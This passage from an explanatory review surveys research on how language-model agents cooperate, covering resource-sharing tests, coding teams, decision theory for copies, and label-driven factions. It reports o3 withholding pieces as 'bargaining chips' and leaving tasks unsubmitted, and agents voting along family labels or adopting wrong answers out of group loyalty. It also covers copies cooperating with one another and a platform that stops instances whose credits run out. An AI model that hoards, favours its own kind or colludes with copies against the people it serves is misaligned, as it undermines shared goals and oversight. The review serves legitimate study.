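| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Under the normal rules, o3 finished a third as many tasks as the less capable o3-mini. General ability did not predict the scores, though eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

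The last two columns are meant to separate unwillingness from incompetence. In one, software automatically requests every missing piece, so a low score suggests that the model is withholding what it has. In the other, software automatically grants every request, so a low score suggests that the model is bad at asking or submitting. By this test, Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing to share but incompetent, while o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini were unwilling to share despite being competent.

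The private notes that the agents wrote each round support this diagnosis for o3. Language about withholding, bargaining or putting one's own tasks first appeared in 39% of o3's notes and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. o3 wrote that one piece would be "a great bargaining chip", although any agent could get any piece for free by asking and receiving an answer.

The diagnosis is much less convincing for o3-mini. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the software took over its requests, even though this should have made the work easier. Under the normal rules, it had answered about 95% of requests, and only about one in a thousand of its notes contained the language of withholding. The many automatic requests may have confused it, since it also began leaving many finished tasks unsubmitted. Selfishness alone doesn't explain o3's behavior, because under the normal rules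 it submitted fewer than half of the tasks for which it had every piece, and so lost revenue of its own.

Yadav and colleagues also tried three remedies. They spelled out the best policy (request what you need, send what others request, submit at once), paid a $1,000 bonus for each piece sent, or hid public notices, the agent's own earlier notes and the other agents' revenues. The bonus raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, while the explicit policy raised it to 63. GPT-5-mini's output rose more with the explicit policy (from 79 tasks to 157) than with the bonus (to 137). Hiding information doubled GPT-4.1-mini's very low output but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's from 132 tasks to 112, perhaps because Sonnet had used that information to follow the group's progress.

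o3 seems to have lacked the willingness to cooperate, among other things. GPT-5-mini's larger gain from the explicit policy suggests that it mainly needed to be told what cooperating involved. Running on the same weights gave the agents neither that willingness nor that knowledge. The prompt referred to the agents by number and did not mention that they were copies, so the experiment does not show whether o3 would have bargained with agents it knew were running on the same model.

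### Testing whether a group is more than its members

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for a direct measure of whether agents are adjusting to one another or merely working side by side, which the number of finished tasks doesn't show. The study used a guessing game played by groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent names a whole number, and the group learns only whether the sum is above or below a hidden target. The agents cannot exchange messages, see one another's guesses or find out how many of them there are. If all ten name the same number, the sum is a multiple of ten, so to reach a target of 53, some agents have to guess differently from the rest.

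Riedl's measure is based on synergy, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. Imagine a lamp that is on when exactly one of two switches is up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, seeing one of them tells you nothing about the lamp, but seeing both tells you everything. Riedl calculated how much two agents' current guesses, taken together, reveal about their next guesses beyond what each guess reveals by itself. He also ran a test on the whole group:

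S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

Here V is the group's total error, X₁ to X₁₀ are the individual guesses, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If S is positive, the group's current error provides more information about its next value than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. Riedl compared the results with shuffled versions of the records, since shuffling would break any real connection between agents.

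He gave 200 groups a plain prompt. In another 200, he gave each agent a different persona, with a name, occupation and personality. A further 200 got personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Synergy appeared under all three prompts, though the evidence comes from pooling many groups. Only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the usual 5% threshold on the whole-group test, which is no more than chance would produce.

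Agents given personas developed more lasting differences, such as some consistently guessing higher than others. The instruction to think about the others strengthened these differences, and the guesses of three agents together reliably helped predict the group's next error only when the prompt included it. However, the share of groups that found the target did not differ significantly between the prompts. In a further analysis, the instruction appeared to help indirectly by increasing synergy, but this result fell just short of statistical significance.

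Thinking about partners therefore changed how the agents behaved together but did not clearly make them more successful. It could also hinder them. Some agents running on the reasoning model Qwen3 got stuck in endless loops, including loops of reasoning about one another's reasoning. The personas gave each agent a separate identity rather than a shared self-conception, and the game rewards agents for being different.

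### Dividing the work on a shared project

Coding agents need to know what the others are doing and who should do what. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate requests from different programmers. The agents' instructions included no common goal, but a run counted as a success only if the final code met both requests. In the hardest cases, both requests required changes to the same piece of code.

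On these cases, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests succeeded 62% of the time, while two agents working in parallel, unaware of each other, succeeded 16% of the time. The pair succeeded 26% of the time when they were told about each other and 20% when they could exchange messages through a shared file, but neither was a significant improvement. When the second agent started from the first one's finished work, they succeeded 54% of the time.

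The agents usually discussed the right piece of code, but about a third of their messages went unread, and recipients read only about a fifth before they began editing. When each agent was also shown the other's request, success rose to 56%. In 85% of these conversations, the agents agreed on who would own the disputed code. Runs with an agreed owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest, though ownership may have been easier to settle on easier tasks. The agents mostly lacked a set time to read messages and a decision about who would edit what.

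*CooperBench* (2026), an earlier test in which agents did know they were teammates, found similar problems. Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 25% of the time, which the paper puts at around 50% below one agent doing both jobs. *AECP* (2026), which proposes a way for coding agents to communicate, summarises the causes: agents ignored plans their partner had announced, failed to make changes they had promised, or never exchanged the information they needed for a joint decision. An agent with the same goal as its partner has no reason to break a promise, but it can still forget it or carry it out badly.

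Larger teams face the same difficulties. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, with a discussion forum and a shared code repository. Agents proposed each change as a "pull request", which could then be merged into the main version. The researchers tracked the fraction of proposals that were merged and the share of code in each agent's files that other agents had written.

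In the 80-agent swarms, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents opened 876 and 980 proposals respectively but left most of them unresolved, often because the proposals conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 agents were the only ones that merged most of their proposals while also working on one another's code. All the swarms produced poor games, including those that merged most of their proposals.

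The researchers also varied how they organised the swarms. One prompt told agents to form teams, another prescribed which teams to form, and a third appointed one agent as chief executive. These prompts made little difference, while the choice of model made a large one. An organisational structure is evidently not enough if the agents can't combine their work.

Agents depend on one another less when they search software for security flaws. Anthropic gave 45 Mythos Preview agents a forum and 15 software projects, and they found 266 flaws. Agents that each searched an assigned section alone found 21. But the forum group also processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the sections assigned to the lone agents. Within those sections, the two groups found a similar number of flaws for the amount of text they processed. Only 12 flaws were found by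 both groups, and the agents in the forum group had built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) ran experiments with 4 to 256 agents to compare ways of deciding on such roles. Another language model graded the work on a scale from 0.25 to 1. The table shows the results for eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini.

| How the agents divided the work | Average quality |
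|---|---|
| One agent assigned roles, and the others worked at the same time | 0.64 |
| Agents worked in a fixed order, saw all earlier work, and chose a role or sat out | 0.72 |
| All agents announced their intended roles at once, then made final choices | 0.51 |
| All agents chose at once, seeing only the roles from earlier tasks | 0.50 |

Announcing intentions all at once was hardly better than not announcing them. With 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, taking turns also scored higher than using a central coordinator, by 0.875 to 0.767. Dochkina credits the freedom to choose roles within a fixed order, but agents taking turns could also see finished work, unlike those under the coordinator. In her separate test of free and fixed roles, letting agents choose their roles raised Sonnet 4.6's score only from 0.574 to 0.594 and lowered that of another model, GLM-5, from 0.574 to 0.519.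 Seeing finished work may therefore have mattered more than choosing a role.

The tests with 256 agents used only the easiest tasks. Quality was 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256, so the extra agents made no measurable difference. About 45% of the 256 agents did not participate.

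## Cooperating because the other agent reasons alike

In a prisoner's dilemma, unlike a game with a common goal, a player gains by promising to cooperate and then defecting, so neither player has much reason to trust the other's promise. A player may still have a reason to cooperate if it expects the other to decide the same way. The clearest case is a single game between two exact copies that cannot communicate and each care only about their own points.

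| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that whatever the agent does, the copy makes the same choice with probability q. Cooperating is then worth 3q, because the agent gets 3 if the copy matches it and 0 if not. Defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q. Cooperating is better when 3q > 5 − 4q, which is when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. If the copy is certain to match, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1.

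How often two agents have agreed in the past is different from q. Two agents that have always defected have always agreed, but their record contains no evidence about what one would do if the other cooperated. Let r be the chance that the other cooperates if the agent cooperates, and s the chance that the other cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth 1 + 4s. If r and s are equal, the agent's choice carries no information about the other's, and defecting is better however likely the other is to cooperate.

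### Evidence or control

This calculation follows evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action it would most like to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory counts only a choice's effects. The agent can't affect what the copy does, so a causal reasoner treats the copy's probability of cooperating as a fixed value c. Cooperating then has an expected value of 3c and defecting 1 + 4c, so defecting is always better, by 1 + c.

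Causal theorists argue that their opponents mistake a sign of a good outcome for a way of producing one. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes a test question about a gene that causes both heart attacks and waking up late. Waking early is evidence that a person lacks the gene, but setting an alarm would not lower their risk of a heart attack. Causal theorists think an agent makes the same mistake if it cooperates so that its copy will cooperate.

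Evidential theorists can reply that the cases differ. Someone who already feels the urge to sleep late learns nothing more about the gene by resisting it. An agent facing a copy can't get the evidence before it decides, because its choice is connected to the copy's through the reasoning it is still doing. Evidential theorists also point out that a pair of evidential reasoners gets 3 each, while a pair of causal reasoners gets 1 each. Causal theorists answer that the causal reasoners did the best they could against copies that defect.

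The two sides have disagreed since 1969, when the philosopher Robert Nozick published a related puzzle called Newcomb's problem, though both accept the same numbers. The disagreement mattered little in practice while only people played such games. But as Conitzer and Oesterheld point out, software is routinely copied, and different people may have near-copies of the same agent act for them.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, extended the argument from copies to strangers in 1983. His idea, superrationality, is that if two players are equally rational and face the same problem, the same reasoning is correct for both, so they will reach the same answer. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. A superrational player resembles a team reasoner, but she wants only her own points and doesn't have to think of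 herself as part of a group.

The argument's weak point is that a causal theorist can accept the symmetry and still defect. One language model defected when Kundu and colleagues told it that the other player was 100% similar. It reasoned that defecting was better whatever the other did, that the other would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. Similarity leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection as possible outcomes, but it leads to cooperation only if the player also treats its own choice as deciding between them.

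### When the copy has already chosen

An agent might cooperate with a copy because it expects the copy to match its choice, or because it counts the copy as itself and the copy's points as its own. In the original game both motives lead to cooperation, so we can't tell from the choice which motive the agent had.

The two kinds of agent can act differently if the copy has already cooperated, the agent knows this, and nothing can alter the copy's move. An agent that relied only on correlation has nothing left to infer about that move, so it compares its own payoffs, 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, and may defect. An agent that counts the copy as itself compares the totals, 3 + 3 = 6 for cooperating and 5 + 0 = 5 for defecting, and still cooperates.

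The agent's knowledge matters here, not the order of play. If the copy has already moved but the agent hasn't learned what it did, the agent's own choice is still evidence about the copy's, so an evidential reasoner still cooperates.

Ordinary concern for another can also lead an agent to cooperate in this test, so cooperation doesn't prove that the agent regards the copy as itself. If the agent gives the copy's points a weight of w, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so it cooperates whenever w is above 2/3. The choice also depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 7 instead of 5, even an agent that counted both scores as its own would defect, since 7 + 0 is more than 3 + 3.

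Some decision theories complicate the test further. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, treats a choice as the output of a procedure that may be running in several places at once. Updateless theories tell an agent to follow the plan it would have chosen before it learned which situation it was in. Suppose one copy moves first, the other sees the move, and each had an equal chance of either role. If both plan to cooperate when moving first and to answer cooperation with cooperation, each gets 3. If they plan instead to answer cooperation with defection, the second mover gets 5 and the first gets 0, an average of 2.5. An agent that commits to the better plan will cooperate even after seeing the copy cooperate, although it wants only its own points and regards the copy as someone else.

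Defection in this test is therefore fairly good evidence against a shared self-conception, but cooperation is weak evidence for one. An experimenter could narrow the explanations for cooperation by having an operator set the copy's move and telling the agent from the start that it would always move second. An updateless agent would then gain nothing from a cooperative plan, unless its planning goes back to a point at which it might have been the other copy. But an agent that counts the copy as itself would still have the same reason to cooperate.

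### Programs that read each other

Economists and computer scientists avoided the philosophical dispute by analysing the people who design the agents. Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea in 2004, after others had proposed earlier versions. Alice and Bob each write a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program reads the other's text before it chooses. Alice's program therefore affects what Bob's program does, and even a causal theorist will take that effect into account. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither Alice nor Bob could do better by submitting a different one.

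The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the two submitted texts are identical and defects otherwise. When Alice and Bob both submit this program, each gets 3. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1. The program needs no view about who it is, since it only checks whether two texts match.

An extra space in one of the texts is enough to make both programs defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds run by AI systems that both publish their code. Each fund's code would include parts specific to its own local causes, so the texts would never match, even if both funds would benefit from cooperating.

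A program could instead run the other program to see what it does, but if each starts by running the other, neither ever finishes. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, after about 100 levels on average. Each program above it copies the one it simulated, so the original programs always cooperate. A program that always defects against this one gets 5 one time in a hundred and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 1.04, so Alice has no reason to submit it. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will.

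These programs can cooperate with opponents whose code is quite different from their own. They must correctly predict how the other program will respond, but they can do so without assuming that the two are alike.

### Cooperation that depends on a measure of difference

Agents rarely get to see each other's full code. Transparency also brings back the problem of equilibrium selection, since it makes many new equilibria possible, some worse for the players than the original one. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked what agents could achieve if they saw only a single number measuring how different their policies were.

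Their main example has the same payoffs as the game against a copy, except that a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. Alice and Bob each choose a tolerance, and an agent cooperates if the difference it perceives is no greater than its tolerance. The perceived difference is the gap between the two tolerances plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

If Alice and Bob both choose a tolerance of 1, the perceived difference never exceeds 1 and their agents always cooperate. Suppose Alice lowers hers to 0.9 to defect a little more. The gap is now 0.1, so her agent cooperates when 0.1 plus the error is at most 0.9, which happens 80% of the time. Bob's agent cooperates 90% of the time. In this game, a player gets 3 points whenever the other cooperates and 1 point whenever it defects itself, so Alice's average is 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.9, down from 3. She gains 0.2 from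 her own defections but loses 0.3 because of Bob's. If Bob's cooperation were worth less than 2 points to her, lowering her tolerance would have raised her average.

Besides the equilibrium in which both agents always cooperate, there is one in which both have a tolerance of 0.5 and cooperate half the time, and there are others in which both have tolerances of zero or less and always defect. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, which helps designers agree on it. One condition is that the similarity measure never rates any policy as more similar to an agent's own than an exact copy.

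*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* tested neural networks in a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, where they had to learn what cooperating was. Mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −5. When two networks took turns learning the best response to each other, they generally ended in mutual defection across all 26 runs. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. Of these, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average score over all 28 was −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully at the end of this preliminary training, but their cooperation quickly fell somewhat once they began learning against each other.

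### Agents that predict their own choices

In these constructions, the designers do the strategic thinking. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead describes an idealised agent that works out for itself how similar it is to others. A standard learning agent predicts its environment and treats its own policy as separate, while an "embedded" agent also predicts its own actions. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole world, including the agent, so its own choice is evidence about which world it is in.

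Suppose that two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round, so fear of retaliation can't explain what they do. They are copies, but they don't know it. Each starts with a probability α that the other is a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's strategy came independently from a common pool. At first they may both defect. But they make the same choice every round, as copies always would and unrelated agents might not, so each becomes more confident that the other is a copy. They begin to cooperate after k rounds, once

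α > mₖ / (1 + mₖ),

where mₖ is the probability that a strategy from the pool would have defected in all k rounds against an opponent that did the same. This amounts to being more than half sure that the other is a copy. If α is 10% and mₖ halves with every round, the agents are 47% sure after three rounds and 64% sure after four, so they defect four times and then cooperate from the fifth round on. But if so many strategies in the pool always defect that mₖ never falls below 1/5, their confidence never rises above 36%, and they defect forever.

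An embedded equilibrium is a stable outcome for agents of this kind. To check that its policy is the best available, an agent has to consider actions it never takes. In a Nash equilibrium, the agent assumes that the others would keep the same policies if it took those actions. Meulemans and colleagues replace this with a "dependency distribution", a shared assumption about which policies can occur together. The agent uses this distribution to evaluate actions it never takes, and what actually happens to evaluate the rest. The policies form an embedded equilibrium if each is the best response by this standard and their actual combination is possible under the dependency distribution.

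For two exact copies, the distribution includes only worlds where both cooperate or both defect. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperating agent that imagines defecting expects 1 instead of 3, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. Mutual defection is not, because a defecting agent that imagines cooperating expects 3 instead of 1. If the distribution instead holds the other agent's policy fixed, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium and both defect.

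The result therefore depends heavily on an assumption from outside the game about how alike the agents are. Meulemans and colleagues defend a strong initial belief that the other agent is a copy on grounds of simplicity, since a world with two identical agents needs a description roughly half as long as one with two different agents. But this argument concerns ideal reasoners, and two particular agents may still differ. The paper also shows that an agent can learn to cooperate because it falsely believes that its environment simply copies its moves, without supposing that the other agent reasons as it does.

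*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents built on large pretrained models. In simplified social dilemmas, agents that planned optimally settled consistently into stable cooperation, where classical theory predicts mutual defection. No one gave them a similarity score. According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents inferred their similarity either from a full record of their dealings with each other or from records of how each had played against the same computer-controlled characters. After direct dealings, agents might also cooperate to return a partner's earlier cooperation, but that explanation fits less well when they have only seen how each other treated third parties.

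### What models do with a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Two cooperators got 2 each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 3 while the other player got 0. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached its highest cooperation rate, 70%, at a score of 80%, then fell back to never cooperating as the score rose further.

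The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated because of the correlation and not for the other agent's sake. They regularly mentioned maximising their own points but seldom mentioned the total for both players, and they made more superrational arguments as the score rose. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why a model acts, but Za, Panos and Čuhel reached a similar conclusion from over 200,000 decisions by seven models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*. Those models cooperated as much with a correlated stranger as with a correlated self. Actual likeness may matter too. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* reports that across 276 pairs of models, those with more similar internal representations cooperated more.

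The models differed in how they interpreted the similarity score. One took 80% similarity to mean that the other agent would make the opposite choice 20% of the time. It valued cooperating at 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. On this reading, cooperating has the higher expected value only when similarity is above 75%. Qwen 3.5 27B assumed that the other agent would defect whenever it didn't copy Qwen's choice, which lowers the threshold to 50%. Two agents could therefore see the same score of 60%, both calculate correctly, and choose differently.

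Kundu and colleagues built an equilibrium concept on an idea close to Qwen's. When a player considers switching from strategy s to s′, it assumes that the other switches too with probability b and otherwise keeps to s. Both playing s is a similarity equilibrium if no switch looks profitable:

u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b·s′ + (1 − b)·s) for every s′

If b is 0, this is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, the players must choose the strategy that is best for both when both use it.

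The concept also applies to games with little or no conflict. In Skyrms's stag hunt, a hunter gets 3 from hunting hare and expects 4b from switching to stag, so joint hare hunting stops being stable when b is above 3/4. In Hi-Lo, with payoffs of 10 and 1, both choosing Low stops being stable when b is above 1/10. Agents that believe they would change their minds together can therefore escape a poor equilibrium without talking. This belief helps much less when they need to choose differently, as with the parser and the linker.

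### When agents misjudge their likeness

Each way of cooperating depends on a different belief, and none of them requires the agent to think that the other is itself.

| Basis for cooperation | What the agent or its designer must believe | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential reasoning or superrationality | The other will probably make the same choice | A partner that reasons differently defects |
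| Identical programs | The other program has the same text and will run as shown | A harmless difference prevents cooperation |
| Simulation or proof | The other program will respond to cooperation with cooperation | The published code is not the code that runs |
| Measured difference | The measure reflects how the other will decide | The agent tolerates a partner that is too different |
| Embedded equilibrium | If the agent chose differently, the other would too | The agents are less closely related than they assume |

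An agent can do worse by overestimating or underestimating q, the probability that the other agent makes the same choice. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that estimates q at 0.9 expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. If the true value is 0.5, it gets only 1.5 on average, while defecting would have given it 3. If two exact copies estimate q at 0.6, both defect and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would have got by cooperating.

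Having the same weights doesn't guarantee a high q. Kundu and colleagues note that two agents are exact copies only if they share the base model, its numerical precision, the surrounding software and the instructions. Two instances that work for rival customers have different instructions, so they aren't exact copies. Small doubts about each agent also add up in larger groups, such as a stag hunt with many hunters. If each of fifteen other agents independently has a 0.95 probability of following an agent's change of plan, the probability that all of them follow is only about 0.46.

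Models also distinguish poorly between relevant and irrelevant evidence of similarity. Kundu and colleagues told five models that a score came from comparing their answers with the other agent's on a named test. The models responded similarly whether the test covered moral dilemmas, personality or scientific knowledge. In two conditions, the score came from coin tosses or die rolls unrelated to either agent, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more when it was high. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised these scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

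Models tended to rate their similarity to others highly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the models often gave different answers, and similarity scores based on their actual agreement led to almost constant defection, with an average payoff of 1.02. When each model instead read the other's answers and explanations and judged their similarity, the average rose to 1.62, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation. The high ratings raised the average payoff because other models gave them too. A model that cooperated because of a high rating would get nothing against GPT-5.4 mini, which had defected at every score in the first experiment.

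## What happens when agents are told who the others are

A label identifies another agent but, unlike a similarity score, gives no information about how that agent decides. If the members of a group already want the same outcome, labels seem to give them no reason to act differently. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels affect their behavior anyway.

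The researchers formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents running on open-weight models from three to five families, including Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. In some runs, the agents knew one another only by number. In others, each agent saw its own model family and everyone else's. In a third set of runs, the researchers shuffled the labels so that every agent had a false family name, which the others saw too.

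### Labels that split a group with a common goal

The groups played two games. In Leader Election, each agent votes every round for a leader who will speak to humans for the group. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, the agents vote to remove one another, and each removal takes about two thirds of the votes. The group succeeds once it has shrunk to the size of its smallest family, so a group of nine agents from three equal families has to shrink to three. In both games, each agent sends its vote and a short message to two others of its choice every round, and sees only the messages that others send to it.

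To look for factions, Del Giudice and colleagues drew an "agreement graph", with an arrow from each agent to every agent it had contacted. The weight of the arrow from agent i to agent j is

w(i → j) = (times that j's next vote matched the vote i had sent) / (times that i sent j its vote).

If one agent sends its vote to another in five rounds, and the other votes the same way in the next round three times, the weight is 0.6. A standard algorithm then uses the number of matches, 3 in this example, to group agents that often adopt one another's votes into clusters. A clustering score compares these clusters with the labels and is about 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they coincide. Del Giudice and colleagues call it factionalism when the clusters reliably follow the labels and agents also agree more with others who share their label.

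By this test, factions formed in all 24 settings with true or shuffled labels and in none of the 12 settings without labels. The clustering score ranged from 0.02 to 0.08 without labels, compared with 0.24 to 0.53 in Leader Election and 0.55 to 0.76 in Exclusion with true labels.

When the labels were false, the clusters followed the false names. Compared with the agents' real families, those clusters scored at most 0.13 in ten of the twelve settings. They scored higher in the two settings with nine agents split into families of four, three and two, where giving every agent a false name means giving one whole family the same name. The agents also seem to have believed the labels. When asked which family they belonged to, models given a false label repeated it in 78% of answers and named their real family in 11%.

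Names such as Qwen and Gemma might carry reputations, so the researchers repeated the experiment using colours such as teal and coral instead. The groups still split in every setting. In one Exclusion setting the score reached 0.95, higher than with any of the family names.

The labels also made the groups less successful.

| Task | Agents | No labels | Shuffled labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
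| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 96% | 86% |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 85% | 84% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 95% | 89% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 58% | 50% |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Science questions | 9 | 82% | 72% | 75% |
| Science questions | 12 | 72% | 62% | 64% |

The average success rate in the two games fell from 96% without labels to 81% with true ones, not counting Exclusion with 25 agents, which hardly any group won. The labelled groups also took about 30% more rounds and generated about 55% more text.

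In a group of nine, electing a leader took seven votes and the largest family had four members, so every family needed votes from outsiders. But the agents often appealed to family loyalty, which gives an outsider no reason to agree. In one run with shuffled labels, a Qwen model that took itself for a GPT model switched its support to a candidate labelled GPT, explaining that backing a Qwen candidate "weakens our collective influence". The labels may have acted as focal points, so that agents sharing a label agreed quickly with one another but chose different candidates from everyone else.

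The prompts could have made the common goal more explicit. Under the Leader Election prompt, the process would end without a leader if nobody won, with no indication that this was a failure. Under the Exclusion prompt, each agent would win if few enough agents remained, but it was unclear whether those already removed would also win. An agent that wanted to survive therefore had some reason to look for allies, which may be why Exclusion groups split more sharply.

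The results on science questions partly address this objection. The agents elected a leader whose answer to a difficult multiple-choice question became the group's answer, so they had an obvious reason to choose an agent that was right, but factions formed again. In one run, a Qwen agent with the correct answer voted for another Qwen agent with a wrong one, saying that "Qwen models are usually reliable". In the next round, the first agent adopted the wrong answer too, and the group later elected the agent it had voted for.

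Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model families from the agents and keeping that information in the software that manages them. The agents can still have individual identifiers. The agents without model-family labels did best, and they had individual numbers that let them say whom they were voting for.

### Favouring one's own group

*Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents* (Lee, 2026) simulated twenty agents in two groups with invented names, Kappa and Tilon. Over 500 turns, the program paired agents at random, and one agent in each pair chose how to treat the other, for instance by complimenting, criticising or cooperating with it. Each agent kept a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other agent, and these actions raised or lowered it.

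All six models favoured their own group, but only when they could see the names. The effect was small in each encounter. One Qwen3 agent trusted two others equally, but complimented the one from its own group and greeted the one from the other group neutrally. Over 500 turns, such choices added up to a trust gap of 0.014 to 0.100, depending on the model. Criticism and gossip did not increase, so someone who only counted the agents' actions would have missed the bias. Lee tested only small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

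Labels seem to matter less when agents have to give something up to be generous. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) had agents divide ten points between a member of their own group and a member of another. Among the twelve OpenAI models with a clear bias, the label alone typically produced a gap of about 6 points in favour of the agent's own group. When the agents could also keep points for themselves, the gap fell to about 2. Chen found that earlier experiments of this kind, modelled on the minimal-group studies with people, had all left out this option.

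The group behaviour that agents had seen mattered more. After ten rounds of play, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured their own group by a further 3.5 to 8 points, even when keeping points was an option. Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. Favouritism almost disappeared when everyone in the invented history had shared evenly, and all 15 models favoured the other group when their own group had done so. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to behaviour they had observed and had no fixed attachment to their group.

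This fits some of the newest models especially well. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies when it played with copies of itself, but favoured its own group by 5.6 points after reading an invented history in which each group favoured its own members. Claude Opus 5.5 copied favouritism towards the other group (3.2 points) much more than favouritism towards its own (0.8 points).

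Agents' statements about belonging were also a poor guide to their behaviour. After Chen moved agents to a new group, 14 of the 15 models favoured strangers with the new label over strangers with the old one. Three of these 14 mostly said they still preferred their former group, so a questionnaire about group identity would have wrongly predicted their behaviour. The exact numbers also depend on the prompt. Rewriting it in plain prose eliminated the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini.

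Favouritism can also distort how agents combine what they know, which matters even if they share a goal. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed twelve open-weight models a question along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The participants were either unlabelled or labelled by colour, by model family, or as "AI" or "human". The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants were unlabelled, 16.7% when they were labelled as members of the model's own group, and 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another group. However, the models resisted participants labelled "human" hardly more than unlabelled ones.

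When an eighth participant from the other group gave the right answer, the models followed their own group's wrong answer even more often, 21.4% of the time. Soffer and colleagues found that asking the models to reason step by step removed most of these effects and halved the rate for unlabelled participants to 6.7%.

The majority was wrong in all these trials, so resisting outsiders improved accuracy. It would have reduced accuracy if the outsiders had been right. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) controls for answer quality by having one peer from each group argue for a different wrong answer. Soffer and colleagues cite it as evidence that agents more often adopt wrong answers from peers who resemble them. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) reports that agents favour a perceived in-group, though less strongly when they think the outsiders are human.

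### Why an agent gives something up for another

An agent might favour a partner because it cares what happens to the partner, or because it expects to gain from helping. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) designed choices to separate these motives. They told a model that it was one of many instances on a platform, where it earned credits for doing tasks and paid 10 credits a round to keep running. The platform would permanently stop any instance whose balance fell below zero. The model then chose between two packages, each assigning tasks and credits to it and another instance.

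In one kind of choice, the first package gives the other instance 40 credits and the agent nothing, while the second gives the agent x credits and the other instance nothing. If the agent is equally likely to choose either package when x is 10, its exchange rate is 10/40 = 0.25, which means it values a credit for the other instance at a quarter of a credit for itself. An exchange rate of 1 means it values credits for either equally.

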